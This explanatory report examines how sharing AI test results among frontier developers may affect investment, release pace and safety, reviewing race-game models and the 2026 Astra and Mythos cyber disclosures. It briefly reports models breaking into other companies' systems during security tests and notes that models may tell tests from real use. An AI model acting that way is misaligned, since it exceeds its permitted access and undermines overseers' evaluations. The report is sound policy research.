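# What happens when competing AI developers share capability and safety test results

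## What AI developers can share, with whom, and what it might change

Companies that train large AI models test them before release. Some tests measure what a model can do, such as how hard a programming problem it can solve or how long a task it can complete without help. Others assess potential harm, such as whether the model would help someone build a weapon or whether its safeguards withstand an attack. A company can keep the results private or share some of them, and those it shares may reach its competitors.

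This report is about frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the day. They compete for customers, staff and investment. A developer that learns how strong a rival's model is may spend more to catch up, or it may find that it has more time than it feared and test its own model for longer. It is still unclear whether this kind of sharing changes how much the industry invests, how fast it releases models and how safe those models are. No study has measured these effects directly among AI developers.

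In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent a few days evaluating its unreleased model Astra and found large advances in programming and cybersecurity. The company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a danger level in its own safety rules, and published that conclusion the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company did so to be transparent with the public and security specialists. OpenAI also expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in a wide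 range of well-defended software and work out how to exploit them without human direction.

Anthropic, a competitor, had faced a similar choice in April with its model Mythos Preview, and it gave different groups different levels of access and information. It told the newsletter Platformer, for *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that it had briefed senior US officials before the announcement. It withheld the model from the public but gave it to more than 40 organisations for defensive work. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) names Google and Microsoft, which build their own AI models, among them. Everyone else got a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. The card was 244 pages long, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

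### What a developer can disclose

| Kind of information | Example | What a competitor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability result: what a model can do | A benchmark score, or the length of task a model completes | Judge how far ahead or behind it is |
| Method: how a developer produced a capability or a safeguard | A training technique | Copy it |
| Safety result: what harm a model could do or is inclined to do, and how well its safeguards hold | The share of attacks that get past a filter | Check its own model for the same weakness |
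| Vulnerability or incident | A prompt that defeats the safeguards; a break-in during a test | Repair its own systems, or exploit the flaw |
| Decision to stop or delay | A pause in training | Pause as well, or use the time to overtake |

The rows overlap. OpenAI's finding about Astra was both a capability result and a safety result, so in the same sentence OpenAI warned the security community and told competitors that such a model was within reach. Sharing a capability result can also mean sharing some of the method, because a useful account of a test has to describe the tools and instructions that enabled the model to succeed.

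Decisions to stop have a separate row because a rival may respond to them differently than to the finding behind them. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop training it, hold back its deployment, restrict access to similar models already in use and publish no related research. Other developers would then learn of the failure and do the same. If they learned that the capability exists but not that the developer had paused, some would have a new reason to build it.

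### Who receives it

In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer can get the news to competitors by writing to them directly, announcing it publicly, or informing a third party that passes it on. A private message to one rival leaves the others uninformed and may give the recipient an edge over them. A public announcement reaches every competitor, and also legislators, customers and criminals. An evaluator (an outside body that tests models, sometimes from inside the company) or a government office may learn a great deal and tell competitors nothing.

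Developers can also share results in a closed industry pool, which reaches more companies than an exchange with a single rival but keeps the results from the public. The main pool is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six member companies agreed in March 2025 to exchange certain safety and security information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this kind of exchange from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust, while an incident report is a formal notice, normally sent one way to an authority after an event has crossed a defined threshold. The Forum warns that a company will limit what it tells the pool if joining exposes it to reporting duties. The Forum speaks for companies that would bear those duties, but the incentive it describes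 is plausible.

### What might change

The first outcome is total investment, meaning what all developers together spend on research, staff and computing hardware. The total can hide a shift between capability work and safety work. Suppose two developers together spend 200, including 20 on safety, and after they begin sharing results they spend 240, including 22 on safety. Safety spending has risen, but its share has fallen from 10 to about 9 per cent. Which figure matters depends on whether safety work has to keep pace with capability or only reach a fixed standard. Any split between the two is also partly arbitrary, because much of the work serves both. For example, a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell.

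Release pace is easier to observe. One can count the months between a developer's successive models, or between the end of a model's training and its release, though outsiders often don't know when training ended.

Safety has no single measure. Incident counts are the most direct, but a developer that becomes more open will report more incidents even if nothing has got worse. A list of safeguards gives little indication of how well they hold up under attack. Testing time is a useful sign of effort, but a more dangerous model needs more testing. A change in all three measures would be fairly convincing evidence that safety had changed, unlike a change in only one.

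### Why cautious companies might still cut corners

Game theory is a way to reason about developers whose best choice depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own. All the players may still prefer another outcome that none of them can reach without the others. A race to the bottom ends in this kind of equilibrium. Each developer cuts safety because its rivals do, until all are less safe than they would be if they had chosen together.

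Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. In their simplest version, each of two companies either develops responsibly or does not. The letters below come from their paper and stand for what the first company can expect to gain. The numbers are made up for illustration.

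| | Rival is careful | Rival is not |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | a = 10 | b = 0 |
| **Company is not** | c = 8 | d = 4 |

If p is the probability that the rival will be careful, the company does better by being careful when

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

With these numbers, the condition is p > 2/3. The companies are in equilibrium if both are careful or if neither is, and which equilibrium they reach depends on trust. Askell and colleagues use the inequality to identify five changes that would favor care: more confidence that the other company will be careful (p), a larger gain from mutual care (a), a smaller loss from being careful alone (b), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (c), and a worse result when nobody is careful (d).

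Information can affect several of these factors, and not always in the same direction. Evidence about conduct, such as how long a company tests its models or how it decides on a release, can raise p. That is why the three authors see openness as a source of trust, preferably built up in small steps so that neither side risks much at any one step. News that two companies are almost level can raise c, because the authors expect a close race to increase what a company gains by not reciprocating. If c rises from 8 to 12 in the table, the condition becomes p > 2, which is impossible for a probability. A company then does better by being careless whatever its rival does, and reassurance about the rival's conduct won't help until something else, such as liability for accidents or regulation, changes the payoffs.

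The model is deliberately simple. Real companies choose how much care to take, deal with each other repeatedly (which makes cooperation easier, since each can retaliate later), and cannot always tell whether a rival has kept its word. The model also assumes that being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that this may be false, because late entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If so, the pressure to cut corners is weaker from the start.

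### The case against openness

In economics, spillover is the share of one firm's research benefit that reaches its rivals without payment. High spillover gives firms less reason to do research, because competitors get part of the return, but it also saves those competitors from repeating the work. In the study of risk, an information hazard is the harm that follows when people learn something true. For instance, an attacker could learn from the Astra announcement that a certain kind of automated break-in is now worth attempting.

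In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered openness by all developers and by a single company. If a law or professional norm forced all developers to be open, each would lose some of the profit from owning its ideas exclusively and might invest less. They would still have some reasons to invest, because copying takes time, which gives the originator a head start, and because able researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom left the net effect of such a rule undecided. He thought a single company that chose to be more open would plausibly speed up progress, but he cited an economic model in which such openness crowds out enough private research to slow growth.

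His larger worry was the last stage before AI becomes far more capable than people. When everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the developers, and the leader's margin shrinks. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to design, install and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a nine-month lead can add it and still finish first, but one with a three-month lead can add it only by letting a less careful competitor go first. Safeguards that make a system slower or less capable create the same problem. And the more competitors there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

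This argument mainly concerns methods. Publishing an algorithm narrows the gap between developers, whereas publishing a test score changes what they believe about the gap, which may lead them to speed up or slow down. Bostrom treated openness about capabilities separately and judged its effect mixed, because it can help society prepare and direct safety funding to where it is most needed, but it makes the race worse in some models. He had almost no reservations about openness on safety techniques, as long as it does not reveal too much else. He also thought that safety work might gain more from outsiders than capability work does, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works.

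### The case for publishing capability results

Supporters of publishing what language models can do accept that it may attract investment, but think the benefits outweigh this drawback. Developers who underestimate what a thief could do with their models will guard them poorly. Safety tests can also fail because testers wrongly assume that a model cannot tell a test from real use. Governments, too, tend to act on capabilities that have been demonstrated.

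They expect publication to speed up progress only slightly. People who build models already have a good sense of their strengths, so published results mostly inform everyone else. Money that arrives early uses up easy improvements and runs into shortages of chips and trained staff, which leaves less room for acceleration later. Suppose publication speeds up progress by one day now but slows it by half a day later, when systems are more dangerous. The later delay makes up for the earlier speedup if a day is worth twice as much to safety research then. It might be, since researchers could study actual failures instead of guessing at them. However, nobody has measured these quantities, and the argument is weaker if competitors have money and chips to spare.

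Developers might also treat a test for dangerous capabilities as a contest and boast of the highest score. An evaluator could reduce this risk by publishing only the best result on each task across all the models it tested, without naming the model that achieved it.

Much of the disagreement is about whether published results surprise competitors, which would feed the race, or officials and the public, which would feed oversight. Axios had already reported that OpenAI and other large technology companies were working on models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview, so outsiders probably learned more from its announcement than rivals did. Still, rivals learned that a competitor had succeeded rather than just that it was trying, and that could well move a deadline.

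### Why cause is hard to establish

In an ideal study, researchers would show some developers their rivals' results, withhold them from others, and compare what each group did next. There are too few frontier developers for this comparison to work well, and they choose what to disclose and when. A company may publish a result because it has already decided to slow down, or because the result makes it look strong. In both cases, the disclosure results partly from what the study is trying to explain.

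The events of August 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether one developer's disclosure changed another's behavior. OpenAI disclosed the Astra finding and tightened its controls at the same time, and the finding explains both. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, gave further reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards, including an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and rapid progress in OpenAI's own research. Within a few weeks OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during security tests, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*. If Anthropic or Meta had become more cautious that month, the cause could have been OpenAI's announcement, their own security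 test incidents, or general alarm among all three companies.

Once a model is on sale, a competitor can buy access and run its own tests, whatever the developer chose to disclose. So if a model will soon be on the market, privately sharing its capability results mostly gives competitors earlier or more exact knowledge of what they would have found out anyway. Sharing makes a larger difference for models that stay inside the company, which outsiders can observe least.

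## One-shot race models: when knowing a rival's capability raises the risk

Game theorists have used one-shot models to study how knowing a rival's capability affects safety. In these models, all competitors decide once, simultaneously, how much safety to give up for speed. In the best-known model, disaster usually becomes more likely as the teams know more. Later papers have changed its assumptions a few at a time, and the result holds up better under some changes than others.

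### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so adding safety slows the team by an equal amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s; otherwise, it causes a disaster that hits all the teams equally.

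A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The size of µ matters just as much. A team gains one point by dropping every precaution, so at µ = 4 differences in capability mostly settle the race, while at µ = 0.5 even the weakest team can overtake a fully careful rival by dropping enough precautions.

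The three authors worked out the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know.

With no information, a team doesn't know any team's capability, including its own. If it lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so its expected payoff rises by about εse/µ. But its AI is also more likely to fail in the one case out of n in which the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en).

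With private information, a team knows its own capability x and nothing about the others. The reasoning is the same, except that its chance of winning now depends on x. Safety rises with capability because a weak team seldom wins and so has little to lose from being unsafe when it does.

With public information, every team knows every team's capability, and the leader sets its safety level according to the gap Δ between its capability and the second team's. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning would be worth roughly s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team gives up when these two values are equal, at s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, which leaves a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

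| What a team knows | Equilibrium safety (never above 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Only its own capability, x | x/K, where K = en − e + 1 | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K) if µ < K; Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ K |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) if µ ≥ e |

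Some values from these formulas:

| | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 20% | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |

"No information", the column with the low numbers, means that a team does not know even its own capability, so those numbers are not a case for secrecy. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would solve it. A company that tests its models and keeps the results to itself is in the private case, so the effect of sharing capability results is the difference between the second and third columns. The first column bears on whether a company should measure its own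 progress at all, but a company that did not could hardly tell when its model had become dangerous.

### Why close rivals produce the risk

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 4, a team under private information cuts its safety only if its capability is below 2. The winner's capability is below 2 only if both teams' capabilities are, which happens a quarter of the time. Under public information, the leader cuts its safety whenever the gap is smaller than 1, however capable both teams are, and this happens about 44 per cent of the time.

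Disclosure can make teams more or less safe, depending on their capabilities. If the capabilities are 3.5 and 3.3, both teams are fully safe as long as neither knows the other's capability. Once they find out, the leader drops to a safety level of 0.2. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.2, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 when it doesn't know how far ahead it is, and runs a 25 per cent risk. If it knows the gap, it can choose complete safety. The averages in the table therefore depend on how often each kind of pair occurs.

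As µ grows, weak winners become rare faster than close races do. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the risk shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ under private information but only in proportion to 1/µ under public information. In the table, doubling µ from 2 to 4 cuts the private risk to a quarter and the public risk to a little over half.

The last row reverses the order. Here µ is so small that under private information even the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of only one third. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 also doubles the leader's safety for any given gap under public information, from Δ to 2Δ, but raises safety under private information only from x/2 to x/1.5. A laggard that minds its rival's success less gives up sooner once it sees the gap, so the leader can be more careful. The paper therefore suggests encouraging teams to share more where capability matters little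 and enmity is low, and to guard their knowledge where capability matters a lot or enmity is high. It adds that secrecy can also undermine the trust that an agreement between teams would need.

With public information, each extra team raises the risk, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. With private information, extra teams can lower the risk when µ is large, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team. There are more than two frontier developers, so the five-team row is probably the better guide to the direction of the effect, though not to its size.

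### When the better team can lose

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that rule with a probability of winning. It models two states racing for a military technology. An earlier draft by the same three people, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), covers firms as well as states and focuses on AI throughout.

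If k is a competitor's capability minus its safety, the first competitor wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is, or how surely the better performer wins. At m = 0, each team has an equal chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, the better performer wins about 65 per cent of the time at m = 6 and 88 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer's chance of winning approaches 100 per cent, and the model becomes the two-team version of the older one.

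According to the draft, m would be high for AI if progress came from running known algorithms on more computing power, because a company with more of it could count on staying ahead. If nobody knew which algorithm would work, luck would play a larger part and m would be low.

In the formulas below, F(c) is the probability that a competitor's capability, after luck has been added or subtracted, is below c, and e still stands for enmity.

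| Information | Equilibrium safety (never above 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | µ / (2e[F(µ) − F(0)]) | 1 − s |
| Private | ∫ F(c)ᵉ dc / F(x)ᵉ, integrated from −∞ to x | 1 − (2/µ) ∫ s(x)F(x) dx, integrated from 0 to µ |
| Public | No general formula; as m → ∞, Δ/e for the leader and (1 − e)Δ/e for the laggard | 1 minus the winner's safety, averaged over all pairs of capabilities |

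The effect of luck is easiest to see in the formula for the no-information case. Recklessness gives a developer less advantage when luck can cancel it, so the risk falls as luck matters more. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the values behind the paper's main example, the risk is 20 per cent in a perfectly decisive race, about 11.5 per cent at m = 10 and under 1 per cent at m = 5.

Under private information, too, any nonzero risk always rises with m, and the risk is always at least as high as with no information. Whether private or public information is safer depends on m. In the main example, public information is safer below m = 6 and more dangerous above it. Rivals who know they are close in capability are the most sensitive to m. They restore their precautions quickly as m falls, because a small cut in safety hardly helps them once luck matters. Under private information, a weak competitor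 never learns that it is outclassed, so it keeps taking risks as m falls further.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe public information as the worse case only when decisiveness is high. At a decisiveness of 6, a competitor that abandoned all safety would beat an equally capable and fully careful rival 99.8 per cent of the time. It is hard to say whether any AI developer has been in that position. A company that skips its safety tests may ship a few weeks earlier, but no company has yet won permanently through a lead that short.

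The article also prints a condition for public information to be the more dangerous case in a perfectly decisive race:

µ > ((e + 1)³ + e²) / (3e).

The article's condition for public information to be more dangerous than private appears to contain a misprint. At e = 1 it requires µ to be above 3, but Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for the same race give a risk of 41.7 per cent with public information and 33.3 per cent with private when µ = 2. Deriving the condition from those formulas, for µ of at least e + 1, gives a square where the article has a cube. The same formulas give 49.5 per cent for both cases at µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, so in the article's own example, the extra danger of public information above m = 6 must fade again as m becomes very large. The finding that the order can switch does not depend on this condition, but the example is weak evidence that openness greatly increases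 the risk.

A more practical difficulty is that the averages cover every pair of competitors that chance might produce, whereas real developers may already suspect that they are close. For two exactly equal rivals under public information, the equilibrium conditions in the draft reduce to a safety level of s = 2/(me). At m = 5 and e = 0.9 this is 0.44, a 56 per cent chance of disaster. At the same m, the private-information formula gives a competitor at the top of the capability range a safety level of almost 0.9. So although public information is safer on average at m = 5, two strong and evenly matched competitors would be safer without it.

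### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the original model only the winner's AI can do harm. Emery-Xu and her or his fellow authors dropped that assumption as well.

In this model, the winner accounts for a share γ of overall safety, between one half and one, and the loser accounts for the rest. If the winner's safety is s₁ and the loser's is s₂, the chance of avoiding a disaster is γs₁ + (1 − γ)s₂. Counting the loser's safety as well brings the model closer to the present market, in which several companies have powerful models in use at once.

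Spreading the responsibility makes the race more dangerous in all three information cases. Each competitor bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer of them. The loser, which tends to be weaker and less careful, now also affects the risk. With no information, equilibrium safety is the earlier value multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). At e = 0.9 and equal shares, that factor is 0.55, which lowers safety from 0.8 to 0.44 in a perfectly decisive race with µ = 1.44. Weak competitors do take more care when their conduct matters even if they lose, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this small effect does not offset the others. In a plain-language summary of the work, they suggest sharing safety knowledge with the leader as one remedy.

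### The historical cases

The article illustrates the model with weapons and space programmes. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built up quickly in response, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The three authors infer that an honest and believable disclosure might have prevented the build-up. They use Sputnik, the first satellite, as an example of disclosure speeding up a race. The Soviet Union launched it publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which was not far behind, sped up its own programme and reached orbit four months later.

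These cases show that both mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model, because they were selected as illustrations and include no measure of how much safety either side gave up. The missile case also involves a false claim, while the model assumes that public information is always accurate. That may be its most useful lesson for AI companies, since a developer has reasons to exaggerate its results to investors, and a rival that believes the exaggeration will think it is further behind than it is.

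### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader might also use what it knows to persuade a laggard to stop. Stafford and Trager (2022) studied such a bargain between two states in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. Unlike the races above, theirs has many rounds. In each, a player can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both. At some unknown point a discovery is "transformative AI", and whoever makes it first gains a lasting advantage.

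Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently. While the deal holds, the leader is sure to arrive first, the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without researching it, and there are fewer accidents because only one side is experimenting.

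Whether both sides will accept the bargain depends on how far behind the laggard is. When ordinary advances bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind drops out, sometimes without being offered anything. When they bring moderate benefits and the final prize is large, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather try to overtake the leader, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share. If the loser's loss is reduced in the same example, the bargain no longer works at all, because the leader has less reason to avoid a race.

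Paying a laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology with it would work. A paid laggard falls further behind every year, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses from the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race. Stafford and Trager found versions of this bargain that hold even when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, for instance when the final discovery is likely to be a long way off or accidents would do serious damage. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries and instead expects transfers on a fixed schedule. That arrangement can collapse if the leader, by bad luck, has nothing new to share when a transfer is due.

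The paper's real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounced nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could develop them. The paper also cites contrary evidence, including studies in which states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

This result concerns methods rather than test results. It is more hopeful than Bostrom's argument that sharing algorithms shrinks the leader's margin, because here the recipient stops doing its own research. To do that, a frontier developer would have to give up the most valuable part of its business, and it is not obvious what a competitor could offer the developer's investors in exchange.

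### How much depends on the assumptions

The most common objection to the original model is that the reward jumps too suddenly. When two teams are level, the slightest cut in safety wins one of them the whole prize, so each has a reason to undercut the other until no safety is left. The 2022 draft calls this assumption extreme. Stafford and Trager also argue that the harm comes less from knowing one's relative position than from knowing exactly what it would take to get ahead. In practice, nobody knows that, and the company that comes second can still sell its product.

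The objection weakens the result but doesn't refute it. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) used a smoother contest, in which a competitor's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Close rivals in this model still cut corners when better performance makes safety harder to achieve. So the jump in the chance of winning explains why safety falls to zero between equals, but some of the danger of a close race remains without it.

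The same paper drops the assumption that capability is fixed in advance. Its competitors buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Cheaper computing for the less productive competitor can then make everyone less safe, because it narrows the gap. A large enough subsidy to a single competitor has the opposite effect, since the others can no longer keep up and the favored one can spend freely on safety. Giving a laggard the leader's methods would probably narrow the gap much as cheaper computing does. A test score wouldn't do this directly, but the laggard's investors might pay for more computing power after seeing it. The model of Armstrong and colleagues doesn't include investment or time, so it rules out this response and can be used to study safety but not total investment or the pace of releases.

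Enmity can also change. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added a promise by every firm to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing then hurts a firm less, because the winner keeps less. Suppose firms pledge half the prize, and each regards the donation as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then falls to an effective 0.625, and with two teams, public information and µ = 2, the risk drops from 41.7 to 28 per cent. Bova and colleagues found that firms would seldom want to withdraw from such a promise after learning each other's capabilities. The calculation assumes that firms believe the promise, but they may not, because such a powerful winner might be able to ignore it.

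The one-shot models do not represent the sharing of safety results, whereas in the bargain that Stafford and Trager studied, the leader can also pass on ways of operating the technology safely. A team in the original race knows its rivals' capabilities but never observes their precautions, and each point of safety it adds always reduces its speed by one point. A shared safeguard that reduced speed by less would presumably help in all three information cases. Capability in these models is also a single exact number, whereas a benchmark score is a rough indicator that a company can choose whether to publish. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that leading AI companies have published capability results and still spent substantial money on safety, contrary to what the 2013 model would predict. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

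The equilibria assume that players calculate perfectly, which is one reason to look at how people behave in laboratory races. The models also have each player decide only once, so players can't respond to each other. In practice, a company can slow down when it sees a rival slow down, or retaliate when it catches a rival breaking its word.

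## Models over time: whether seeing a rival's progress makes a slowdown possible

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better, but said an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask how far two such companies would go if no contract bound them and each could only watch what the other did.

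### Two firms that stop for good

In their model, two firms start with equal technology and improve it at the same fixed speed. Each can stop at any time but can never restart, so a firm's technology level is the time it has spent developing. A firm earns profit continuously, more if its own technology is better and less if its rival's is. While at least one firm is developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

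The hazard λ is the rate at which disaster arrives. With a hazard of 0.2, the chance of disaster in the next hundredth of a unit of time is about 0.2 per cent. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's level, and it never falls as that level rises. Once both firms have stopped, there is no further risk of disaster, and they continue to sell what they have built.

Suppose both firms have reached level t, and one of them wonders whether to develop a little longer while the other stays put. A short extra period dt raises all its future profits by a certain proportion, and it destroys all of them with probability λ(t)dt. If π stands for profit, developing further pays as long as

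∂ log π(t, t) / ∂(own level) > λ(t).

The left side is the marginal log profit, the proportional gain in profit from a little more progress. The frontier can go no further than the first level at which the hazard equals this gain.

Both firms stop by then, whether or not one stops earlier. A firm at the limit whose rival has already stopped is in the position just described, so it stops too. If both are still developing when they reach the limit, either can end the race by stopping, because the other sees this at once and stops rather than continue alone. The best result a firm could get by continuing is to advance while its rival stands still, and at this level even that is worth less than stopping. Continuing is worth less still if the rival also advances.

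Each firm has to see the other's decision immediately. Each also has to know that the other is rational, know that the other knows the same about it, and so on. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to more than two firms, because each firm that stops can count on the rest to follow.

No equilibrium ends below the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at the starting point, so this level is a lower limit. Under the model's assumptions, a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a firm's own progress. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a firm whose rival had made no progress.

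### A worked example

In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for market share. A firm at level x with a rival at level y earns

π = A × exp(βx) × exp(γx) / (exp(γx) + exp(γy)).

Here β is how fast the market's value to the firm grows with the firm's own technology, and γ is how strongly customers respond to a lead. At γ = 1, a one-unit lead gives the firm 73 per cent of the market. The hazard is λ(t) = λ₀ exp(κt).

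For two level firms, the marginal log profit is β + γ/2. With β = 0.3 and γ = 1 it is 0.8. If λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the hazard starts at 0.2 and reaches 0.8 at

t = (1/0.4) × ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 3.47.

The lower limit solves 0.3 + 1/(exp(t) + 1) = 0.2 exp(0.4t), which gives t ≈ 1.91.

If the firms could commit to stopping on the same day, the same formulas imply that they would stop when the hazard reached 0.3. Progress they make together doesn't change their market shares, so only β matters. The hazard formula also gives the probability of a disaster before the hazard reaches each of these levels.

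| | Level at which development stops | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms bound to stop together | 1.01 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 1.91 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 3.47 | 78% |

Every equilibrium lies between the last two rows. With perfect observation the race ends, but much later than the firms would choose, and in this example probably too late. If one firm is expected to stop first, both continue to 3.47. When customers respond more strongly to a lead (γ above about 1.8), the first firm stops early and the second goes somewhat further but stops before the limit.

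Stiffer competition also raises the limit, to 4.68 at γ = 2. At γ = 0 there is no market share to win, and the limit falls to 1.01, the level the firms would choose together. Seeing a rival's progress therefore removes a firm's fear that its rival will keep going after the firm stops, but it doesn't change the reward for being ahead.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Outsiders can't easily see that a company has stopped training a model. They may infer it months later, when an expected release doesn't appear. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a detection lag, a random delay between when one firm decides to stop and when its rival learns of it.

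During the lag, the firm that stopped loses customers to its rival, which keeps improving, and the danger continues because the rival is still developing. If the lag is long enough, stopping alone is never worthwhile, whatever level the firms have reached. There is then an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain sooner or later. Other equilibria in which both stop still exist, so a long lag makes an endless race possible but not inevitable.

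The paper's numerical example uses a simpler profit formula, exp(αx − βy), in which α is the gain from a firm's own progress and β now stands for the damage done by its rival's. With α = 0.5, β = 0.25, a constant hazard of 1 and a discount rate r of 0.1, the danger is already so high that both firms would stop at once if they could see each other. (These numbers violate one condition in the paper, that r exceed α − β, but every value below stays finite.) In multiples of the current rate of profit, the possible outcomes are worth:

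- 10 if both stop now, which is 1/r;
- 1.18 if both race forever, which is 1/(r + λ − α + β);
- 0.74 if one stops and the other never does, which is 1/(r + λ + β).

A firm that stops first gets something between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon the news gets through. It does better than in an endless race as long as the average lag is shorter than

(λ − α + β) / (rα) = 15 units of time.

With a hazard of 1, disaster comes after one unit on average, so at that lag the news would arrive in time only once in sixteen attempts. The gamble is still worth taking because a safe industry is worth much more than a racing one. So in this case, if the rival is sure to respond when it hears the news, the race continues forever only when news travels extremely slowly.

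When news travels fast, each firm would rather stop second, because a firm that continues until it hears its rival has stopped gains a small, permanent lead. Both may therefore continue past the upper limit, each waiting for the other to stop. But a shorter news lag reduces the gain from stopping second, while the loss per unit of time from continuing together stays the same. In the example with fast news, the gain is about 7.5 times the average lag, and the loss from joint delay is 7.5 per unit of time. Waiting longer than one average lag therefore loses more than it can gain. Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that if the hazard stays bounded and a rival's progress always hurts a firm, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

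### Doubt about whether the rival would stop

All of this assumes a rational rival. The paper next supposes that each firm is rational with probability p and is otherwise a "crazy type", which never stops. A sane company that did not believe in the danger would behave the same way.

Two rational firms can now stop in two ways. One can stop first and hope the other follows when it hears the news. Or both can stop at a date they both expect, without waiting for news. In the second case, each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped.

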